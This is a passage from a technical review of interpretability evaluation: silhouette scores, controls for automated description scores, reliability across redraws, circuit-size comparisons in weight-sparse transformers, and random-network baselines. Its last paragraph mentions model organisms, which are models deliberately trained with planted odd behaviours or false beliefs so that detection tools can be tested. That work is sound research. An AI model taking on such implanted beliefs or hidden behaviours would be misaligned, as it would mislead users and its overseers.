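They then calculate a silhouette score for the proposed groups. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average over all heads in each circuit. Greater-than is missing because the method covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

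| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

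Human-made groupings scored clearly better than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the score measures something real. On four of the five tasks, automated groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the human ones. On the fifth, IOI in Pythia, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

However, the human groups don't score very well in absolute terms. Their highest score is 0.21 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the score for coloured objects is practically zero. For acronyms, the best automated groupings score 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human ones. We can't tell from the score whether the automated groupings are better or just suit this measure. They are also the best of many runs, while the human grouping was attempted only once.

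Swapping heads could produce two kinds of mistake. Two heads in different layers can do the same job but read and write along different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would stop both from working. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little, even if they do entirely different things. This would be a particular problem for backup heads, which the experiment on GPT-2 small left out.

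The most important limitation is that the score never uses the descriptions. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token head" would not change the silhouette score, because the groups would still contain the same heads. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept for checking groupings, and it can help choose between several runs of an agent. Testing a description's wording still requires deriving a prediction from it and intervening, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed the position of the repeated name separately from the name itself.

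## Checking that a description score depends on the description

A high description score can come from a good description or from test items that give the answer away. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether a description predicts a feature's behaviour on new texts better than an uninformative baseline does. Five checks help to find out:

1. Give each component another component's description and score it again.
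2. Find the best score that a rule can get on the same test items without reading any description.
3. Draw new example texts from the same corpus and repeat the scoring.
4. Repeat it on a different corpus.
5. Have a different language model write the descriptions.

The score should drop sharply in the first check and exceed the rule's score in the second. It should change little in the other three, although a new corpus can change it for legitimate reasons.

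### Shuffled descriptions

Shuffling keeps the components, texts and scorer, and changes only which description goes with which component. When Paulo and colleagues did this, detection and fuzzing fell to 51%, close to guessing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found similar drops with two other scorers:

| Scorer | Test | Own description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|---|
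| Jev | Simulation, 49 learned features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Simulation, 49 learned features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | Simulation, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev | Detection, 50 learned features | 0.803 | 0.504 |

(Guessing scores 0 on simulation and 0.5 on detection.)

Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its design and training data are not public, and it could have trained on the neuron data, which OpenAI released in 2023. The Llama result is useful because anyone can repeat it.

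Two small open models of the same kind as Jev failed the check. On the 400 neurons they scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled descriptions, so their scores could not be used to tell whether a description is good.

This test is easy to pass because a random replacement is usually about something completely different. Even a vague description like "the word 'stop'" would pass. Swapping descriptions between components that are active on similar texts would be a harder test.

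Shuffling can also exaggerate how much a description contributes. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from a description and a text. It scored 0.526 on new features, but only 31% of that when the descriptions were shuffled. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of the original score. Presumably the wrong descriptions misled the first model, so its drop reflects both the harm of a wrong description and the benefit of a right one.

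### Rules that never read the description

Neuronpedia stores the answers that language models gave in past fuzzing tests. For GPT-2 small, each test has twenty active texts and five inactive ones. The active texts are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth token is usually the most active and is marked.

Chen tested the rule "yes if the centre token is marked" on 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

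The stored runs don't record which tokens carried marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and guess which version Neuronpedia had used. The stored activations determine the marks on active texts, but a random number generator places the marks on inactive texts, so a wrong guess about its seed would move them. With positions drawn uniformly at random instead, the rule scores 0.880, which is still above 0.838, but it beats the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

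A rule that only counts the marks avoids this problem and scores 0.969. The software marks an active text only where the activation is at least 30% of its maximum, which gives 1.9 marks on average. For inactive texts, it sets the number of marks to the average number of tokens with any activation, rounded up, which gives 3.6 on average. The rule can therefore be to answer "no" whenever the number of marks matches the number used for inactive texts. The main finding doesn't depend on the rebuilt positions, although the exact figure of 0.979 does.

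The giveaway differs between pipelines. In 27 newer runs for Gemma 2, the strongest activation can be anywhere in the window, and the centre rule falls to 0.552. The counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, always marks the same position in inactive texts, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Delphi also reuses its random seed, so 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature were also among the explainer's examples. The detection test in SAEBench uses no marks, so none of these rules apply to it.

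Chen also derives a limit on such rules. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of mark patterns on active and inactive texts. A rule that reads only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of patterns. If 95% of active texts and no inactive ones have fewer than four marks, a counting rule can reach $\tfrac12(1+0.95)=0.975$. If the distributions are identical, no such rule can beat 0.5. One could achieve this by giving each inactive text the mark pattern of a randomly chosen active text, though Chen did not build such a test.

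### Did the language models use these cues?

The language models showed little sign of relying on the centre mark, though the test had too few items to be conclusive. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers correctly rejected all five inactive texts with a marked centre and accepted nine or ten of the eleven active texts without one.

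It is harder to rule out that the three scorers used the number of marks. All three tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The scorers may have picked up on the count, or features that activate on only a few tokens may be easier for both the scorers and the counting rule.

A separate test used Jev to check whether the cues change which features score best. Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred snippets had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on windows cut at random, and the test did not show that the cues reorder features. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the random windows, but the windows were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive texts. Predicting activity only on the centre token scores 0.72 on the centred snippets, well above both Jev and Llama, and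 0.003 on the random windows.

Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule of this kind and falls when the descriptions are shuffled. This test seems too strict for a language model that never trained on such items. If the model scores 0.84 with the right descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones, it has evidently used the descriptions, even if a rule could have scored 0.98. But in that case the level of the score is a poor guide to how good the descriptions are, and it can't safely be compared with a score from another pipeline.

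### Finding the right text or the right token

Simulation tests usually mix strongly activating texts with random ones, so a scorer can get a fair correlation just by identifying which texts are active. Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 in one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though it doesn't show which token in the first text is active.

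Chen splits the correlation over all tokens into a part within texts and a part between them:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between texts}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between activations and predictions after subtracting each text's average from both, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average activations and average predictions, weighted by text length. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in activations that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

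If a scorer predicts the same value for every token in a text, $\hat\eta$ is 1, the within-text part disappears, and the score can be at most $\eta$. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.38, so the prediction got the highest score possible without distinguishing between tokens in the same text.

For 400 neurons from OpenAI's original work, $\eta$ averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations average only 0.160. Someone who knew each text's average activation and nothing about its tokens would therefore outscore GPT-4. OpenAI's files also list the five most active texts first, and predicting activity on every token of those five scores 0.227. (Chen came up with this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts.)

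The split also helps when comparing scorers. Jev outscored GPT-4 on these neurons by 0.037, but 0.027 of that lead came from the between-text part, and Jev had no lead in rank correlation. On the windows cut at random, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from the within-text part, so it was mostly predicting which tokens activate the feature.

### Redrawing the examples

A score that depends on the description should also stay similar when it is measured again. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, using learned features from Pythia 160M and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus. The researchers redrew the examples five times per feature. Each time, they sampled ten of the 100 texts that activated the feature most, had a language model write a new description, and scored it.

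They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.04 and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.8. If the variance between repeated scores is 0.12 instead, the ICC is 0.25. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can be slightly negative when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features.

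The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

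All four scores agreed poorly between draws. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from any two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections of ten would, which is less than one shared feature on average among the 239 Pythia features in this experiment. A researcher who used these scores to pick features for closer study would get a different list with each draw.

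Changes in the descriptions can't explain all of this variation. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws, although the paper describes average scores as mostly stable. With 239 features and a standard deviation of about 0.3, the averages would differ by only a few hundredths if each feature were sampled independently. Something must have affected many features at once, perhaps the choice of test texts. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, these shared shifts make up roughly 40% of the variation in the scores. They lower the ICC but can't change the order of the features, so they don't explain the poor overlap between the top tens.

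The published simulation prompt also calls for one prediction per text, although the paper describes a token-by-token score, so the results may not apply to the usual version of the score.

### Pipeline choices against dictionary architecture

The researchers also compared the effect of these choices with that of using a different type of sparse autoencoder. In the main text, the draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the architecture accounts for less than 7%. The appendix gives 50% and 2%. Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more variance than the architecture did for every score on both models. But the appendix's percentages add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so they seem to cover only the variation caused by the factors that the researchers changed.

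We can still compare architectures despite these results, because a comparison averages over hundreds of features and independent errors mostly cancel. Shifts that affect all features at once do not cancel, so the jumps between draws are more worrying than the noise in single features.

### Changing the corpus, the explainer and the wording

Low agreement between corpora can be legitimate, since a feature may have a clear meaning in prose but rarely be active in code. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that this can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The reported overlap between the ten best features was 0.68 times the overlap expected by chance. But two random sets of ten from about 190 features share only about half a feature on average, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance.

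The corpus also determines which features can be scored. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 were active at least once in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Requiring each feature to be active in at least ten texts cut the number of Apertus features by about half.

Detection was the most robust to changing the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini. The scorer was always Gemini Flash, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of scorer matters.

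They also reworded each description three times without changing its meaning. Simulation and detection scores barely changed, which suggests that these scores depend on a description's meaning. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it seems because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them.

Fuzzing scores were not consistent even between paraphrases, and the paper concludes that fuzzing is sensitive to wording. A simpler explanation may be noise, which can produce a low ICC even in small amounts if features hardly differ in their scores. On Pythia, average fuzzing scores were only between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Paulo and colleagues got much higher fuzzing scores, so the problem may lie in this paper's version of the test.

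Checking that repeated descriptions resemble each other is not enough. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.82 and 0.95, even where the scores varied widely, but the paper does not report the similarity of unrelated descriptions, so we can't tell whether 0.82 is high. A shuffled baseline would be useful here too.

The study tests reliability, not validity. A score that measured only how sharply a feature is active could be the same every time without depending on the description. The researchers recommend, at minimum, repeating the scoring on new draws and checking that the ICC is at least 0.5 and that the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance. Redrawing the test texts with the description fixed, then generating new descriptions with the texts fixed, would also help separate two sources of noise.

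### Descriptions that are slightly wrong

A shuffled description is usually completely wrong, but a useful score should also fall when a correct description becomes too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for this on neurons from vision and language models.

Both tests start with labels showing which inputs fit a neuron's correct description. One test removes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other marks random inputs as positive until there are twice as many positive labels, to imitate a description that is too broad. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The metric also had to pass on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

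The table shows the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell. Precision and recall mean the same as in Huang and colleagues' test.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% | pass |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
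| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Correlation, half of the inputs strongly active | 88% | 60% | fail |

Cosine similarity and the Jaccard similarity between active and fitting inputs also passed. However, adding a constant to all activations changes cosine similarity considerably.

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 texts and its description fits those 100 and another 100, balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, but the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67.

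Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts doesn't solve this, because a small random sample rarely includes any of the extra texts. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the artificial random labels with the labels of a real, broader category.

A second experiment used neurons whose correct concept is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. It measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, when computed on random inputs, but only 0.66 on a sample with many strongly active inputs, which is a reason to distrust the sampling used in the original simulation scores. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80 and the F1 score 0.81, so a metric that fails the label tests can still be good enough for choosing between quite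 different concepts.

A rare feature is active on few random inputs, so scoring its description takes many of them. An evaluator can instead sample active and inactive texts separately and weight them by how common they are, but estimating a low false-alarm rate still takes thousands of inactive texts.

Some tests use texts that a language model writes from the description. These tests tend to favour narrow descriptions, as SAEExplainer's training does. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining such a test with a measure of recall on existing texts, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL.

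## Comparing models or training methods by these scores

Claiming that a training method makes models more interpretable requires comparing scores from at least two networks. One network may score better because it is easier to understand, but it may also score better because it is worse at the task, suits the search algorithm better, or has parts that the score counts differently. A test of the claim has to rule out these other explanations.

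### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a claim of this kind about transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

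To compare these models with ordinary (dense) ones, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They then looked for the smallest circuit that does each task well enough. The nodes in these circuits are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single dimensions that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, all much smaller than a whole attention head. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

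The search works as follows:

1. Give every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise, the search mean-ablates it at every token position, using averages over the pretraining text.
2. Run the task and add up the task loss and a penalty for each node in the circuit.
3. Use gradient descent to lower this sum. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.
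4. Afterwards, choose how many nodes to keep so that the circuit just reaches a target loss. The usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.
5. Rescale and shift the circuit's logits to make the loss as low as possible.

Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings. When a sparse and a dense model had the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged task performance, so the circuits also passed a necessity test.

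One of the circuits led to a successful prediction about the whole model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this average, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence for the account of the circuit. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way, which hints that they count brackets by a similar method, even if they spread it over more weights.

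### What the 16-fold difference counts

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size in edges, but their search removes nodes. In a dense model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each node in the circuit is connected to every other node it could read from. If 15 neurons read from 15 channels, the circuit has 225 edges, even if most of them carry almost nothing. In a sparse model where each neuron has three connections, a circuit with the same number of nodes has at most 45 edges, a fifth as many.

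Some of this difference is real, because a reader of the dense circuit would have to work out which of the 225 weights matter. But a search that removed edges directly could spare the reader much of that effort, and Gao and colleagues list such a search as a possible improvement. The factor of 16 might shrink if it were applied to both models.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each node's activations with just two values, "low" and "high", and measured how much the task loss rose. A node that still works with only two values is easier to describe, because its exact strength doesn't matter. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones (those with fewer nonzero weights) had smaller circuits but generally did worse on this test. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing.

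### The search also solves a nonsense task

A replication from early 2026 supports the finding about circuit size but casts doubt on what it means. The researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and tested them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified IOI task with "him" and "her", and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured size in nodes, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't depend only on how one counts edges.

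The researcher then ran the search on a nonsense task, where the next word counted as correct was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. On the real pronoun task, a circuit needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The real task needed fewer nodes, so the search does respond to what the model has learned. But the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created most of that circuit by choosing what to switch off. (Earlier work had already found that masks of this kind can make image networks with random weights perform well.)

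Suppose the real task takes 10 nodes in a sparse model and 100 in a dense one, and the nonsense task takes 30 and 300. The sparse model's circuit is a tenth the size on both tasks. The difference would then mostly reflect how easily the search can assemble any behaviour from the model's parts, rather than how compactly the model stores the rule for pronouns. A comparison of circuit sizes should therefore include the nonsense task on both models.

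### Circuits that work differently from the model

Parts of the circuits also behaved differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works because the nodes that supply its content respond almost only to names. In another circuit, a node is negative on female names, but in the full model it is positive on male names. A description based on the pruned circuit would be wrong about the model.

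The clearest failure occurs on new prompts. In the simplified IOI task, the sentence mentions two people, and the right pronoun matches the first. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could get them right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. This shortcut always gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender.

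The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, while the full model averaged 81%. The model can't have been relying on the shortcut, but the search often found circuits that did. The circuits also differed from seed to seed, although all 77 would have passed the original test.

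These failures may be less common in OpenAI's circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, whereas the replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for the simple pronoun task then needed about 100 nodes.

The researcher blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising, which seems right. Even if this algorithm describes sparse models badly, they may well be easier to understand, but the small circuits it produces are weak evidence of that.

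### How rescaling makes a weak circuit look strong

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the residual stream left out. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating most of the network makes the residual stream smaller, so this division amplifies whatever is left.

Suppose the full model's residual stream has 5 units in the direction that favours the right answer and 12 units in unrelated directions. Its length is $\sqrt{5^2+12^2}=13$, so after rescaling to length 1 the useful part is $5/13=0.38$. A pruned circuit's residual stream has 1 unit in the useful direction and 0.75 in unrelated ones. Its length is 1.25, so the useful part becomes $1/1.25=0.80$. The circuit contains a fifth of the model's useful signal but favours the right answer about twice as strongly.

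One remedy is to divide the circuit's residual stream by the value from the full model's run. The useful part would then be only $1/13 \approx 0.08$. When the researcher tried this, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. This freezing of the rescaling therefore closes one loophole but does not make the circuits reliably faithful.

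The last step of Gao and colleagues' search, which rescales the circuit's logits, can have a similar effect. If a circuit favours the right token by only 0.2 logits on every prompt, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.2})=0.60$, far above the target. Multiplying its logits by 10 reduces the loss to $\ln(1+e^{-2})=0.13$, which meets the target. Gao and colleagues added this step because the pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether it is justified in general.

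### Ablations that the search cannot exploit

A wider model gives the search for a small circuit more chances to find one that works by accident. With 1,000 nodes, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible circuits of 10 nodes, and with 10,000 nodes, about ten billion times as many. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for a set of nodes chosen at random, but the search looks for the rare sets that help.

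In a reply to the replication, another researcher described a similar problem in related work. They proposed that the search ablate a random part of what is outside the circuit each time, rather than all of it. A stricter version would let an adversary choose the part whose ablation does the most damage.

Suppose node Q adds 2 to the right answer's logit and node P adds 2 to the wrong answer's, so the full model has no preference. The ordinary search can keep Q and ablate P, which gives a circuit that does the task well. If P is present in half of the runs, this circuit has no preference in those runs, and its loss stays high.

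The nonsense circuit would fail for the same reason. When all the other nodes are present, the circuit is part of the full model, which predicts "he" or "she", not "is" or "when". Leaving many of the other nodes in place should also keep the residual stream closer to its normal size, so there would be less need to freeze the rescaling.

The adversarial search must be limited, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on each prompt. The version described in the reply uses one ablation pattern for a whole batch of prompts. A fair repeat of the 16-fold comparison would run this kind of search on both models.

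### Description scores for networks that have learned nothing

Description scores need a similar control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and performed the fuzzing and detection tests.

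In the larger models, the features of random networks often scored about as well as those of trained ones. In the smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the input) in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores were close to what guessing would produce.

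This last result helps explain the others. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives the same vector every time the word "trainers" occurs, so its activations can indicate which word it has just received. One dictionary feature from a random network was active on "trainers" and another on "Fest", and such features are easy to describe. This regularity disappears when the network receives fresh noise for every word.

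A simple argument shows why random weights need not destroy it. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of concepts of which only a few are active at a time, and $D$ contains a direction for each concept. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so a sparse autoencoder can still look for them. Real networks are not linear, but in toy experiments random MLP blocks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving existing structure or adding new structure matters more in transformers.

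The scores also failed to detect a poor dictionary. For the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller dictionary with only four active features per token. It was clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but its features had similar description scores.

### What still separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in the strongest examples, the entropy is

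$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models, as one would expect if most of their features respond to particular words.

The informative features have both high entropy and a good description score. High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept, because features from the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Trained networks had some informative features, but in random networks, descriptions usually scored worse the more tokens a feature responded to.

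Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. But comparisons of training methods usually rely on averages. Suppose method A gives an average score of 0.84 and method B gives 0.80, while random networks with the same architectures score 0.82 and 0.65. Training then added 0.02 under method A and 0.15 under method B, so the model with the lower score may have learned more describable structure.

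### Self-ablating transformers

Some training methods improve several scores at once, but which version is best may still depend on the score. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories. During training, extra gates kept only the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units in each layer active. The models also learned to predict text without the gates, which the researchers removed after training. In the "local" version, each layer selects its active units based on its own context. The "global" version first runs the whole network and then selects the active units for all layers together.

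The table shows the ordinary model and four of the eight self-ablating models. "Performance kept" is how much of the model's performance remains when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Edges in IOI circuit | Active features per token | Performance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
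| Ordinary | 79 | 7.2 | 0.63 | 5.73 |
| Local, k = 8 | 36 | 5.0 | 0.72 | 6.47 |
| Local, k = 4 | 30 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 6.58 |
| Local, k = 2 | 54 | 4.9 | 0.70 | 6.55 |
| Global, k = 2 | 30 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 6.66 |

All four have smaller circuits than the ordinary model. Their dictionaries also preserve more performance with fewer active features. But local $k=4$, which has the fewest edges of the four, preserves the least performance, even less than local $k=2$, which has the most edges. Stricter gates don't steadily improve any of the three interpretability scores either.

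All the self-ablating models also predict text worse than the ordinary model, with perplexity 13% to 22% higher. Some of the difference in interpretability could be because these models learned less.

Ferrao and colleagues describe their models as less sparse because the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) went up. But doubling every value doubles the L1 norm without changing the number of zeros, so the increase is poor evidence for the subtitle's claim of "less sparsity".

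### A comparison that flips

The circuit sizes in the table come from ACDC with the same threshold for every model, but that threshold can prune much more from a model that does the task weakly. Ferrao and colleagues do not report how well each model does on IOI.

This example assumes two imaginary models whose edge effects add up. For simplicity, the threshold here applies to the logit difference instead of the KL divergence.

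| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Edges that contribute to it | 40 edges, 0.10 each | 10 edges, 0.06 each, and 60 edges, 0.01 each |
| Edges above a threshold of 0.03 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the logit difference these recover | 100% | 50% |
| Edges needed to recover 90% | 36 | 58 |

With the fixed threshold, B's circuit looks a quarter the size of A's, but it recovers only half of B's logit difference. If both circuits have to recover 90% of their own model's logit difference, A's is smaller. In the extreme case, a model that ignores names has no edge above any threshold, so its empty IOI circuit gets the best possible score.

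Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing circuits at the same task loss. But they only require a circuit to give the right answer, not to reproduce the model's outputs, and the replication showed that a circuit can get the right answer by a method the model doesn't use. It would be safer to also require close agreement with the full model, including on prompts not used in the search.

### Describing single weights

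In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models without searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

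To score a function, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the function returned "true", and then everywhere except where it returned "false". Suppose ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If the loss rises by only 0.001 when the weight stays in the "true" places, those places account for 90% of the effect. If it rises by 0.008 when the weight stays in the "false" places, the "false" places account for 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and $1-0.2$, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and returned "true" in no more than half of all places.

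The models included OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia 70M. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the function had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
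| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models from the replication make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Under stricter testing, the ratio of the sparse model's share of describable weights to the dense model's rises from 1.6 to 6.4, but the difference stays at about 8 percentage points. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense models therefore holds here only for the ratio. Still, the strict test leaves hardly any describable weights in the dense model, so it exposes descriptions that only seemed to work.

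Scoring individual weights makes this result harder to interpret. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights, and each one usually matters less. If a weight hardly affects the loss, noise dominates its score, and it is unlikely to pass ten times. The researchers found the same ranking of models when they compared weights with similar effects, which is reassuring, but the dense models had few weights with large effects.

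Percentages can also hide how many weights remain unexplained. In a matrix of 10,000 weights, the sparse model would have 200 nonzero weights, of which about 19 would pass and 181 would fail. In the dense model, about 150 would pass and 9,850 would fail. Judged by the number of weights that fail, the sparse model is far closer to a complete account, even though it has fewer weights with a good description. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

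### How strongly the model shows the behaviour

A behaviour may be easier to find in one model just because that model shows it more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an odd behaviour so that others can test whether their tools detect it. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

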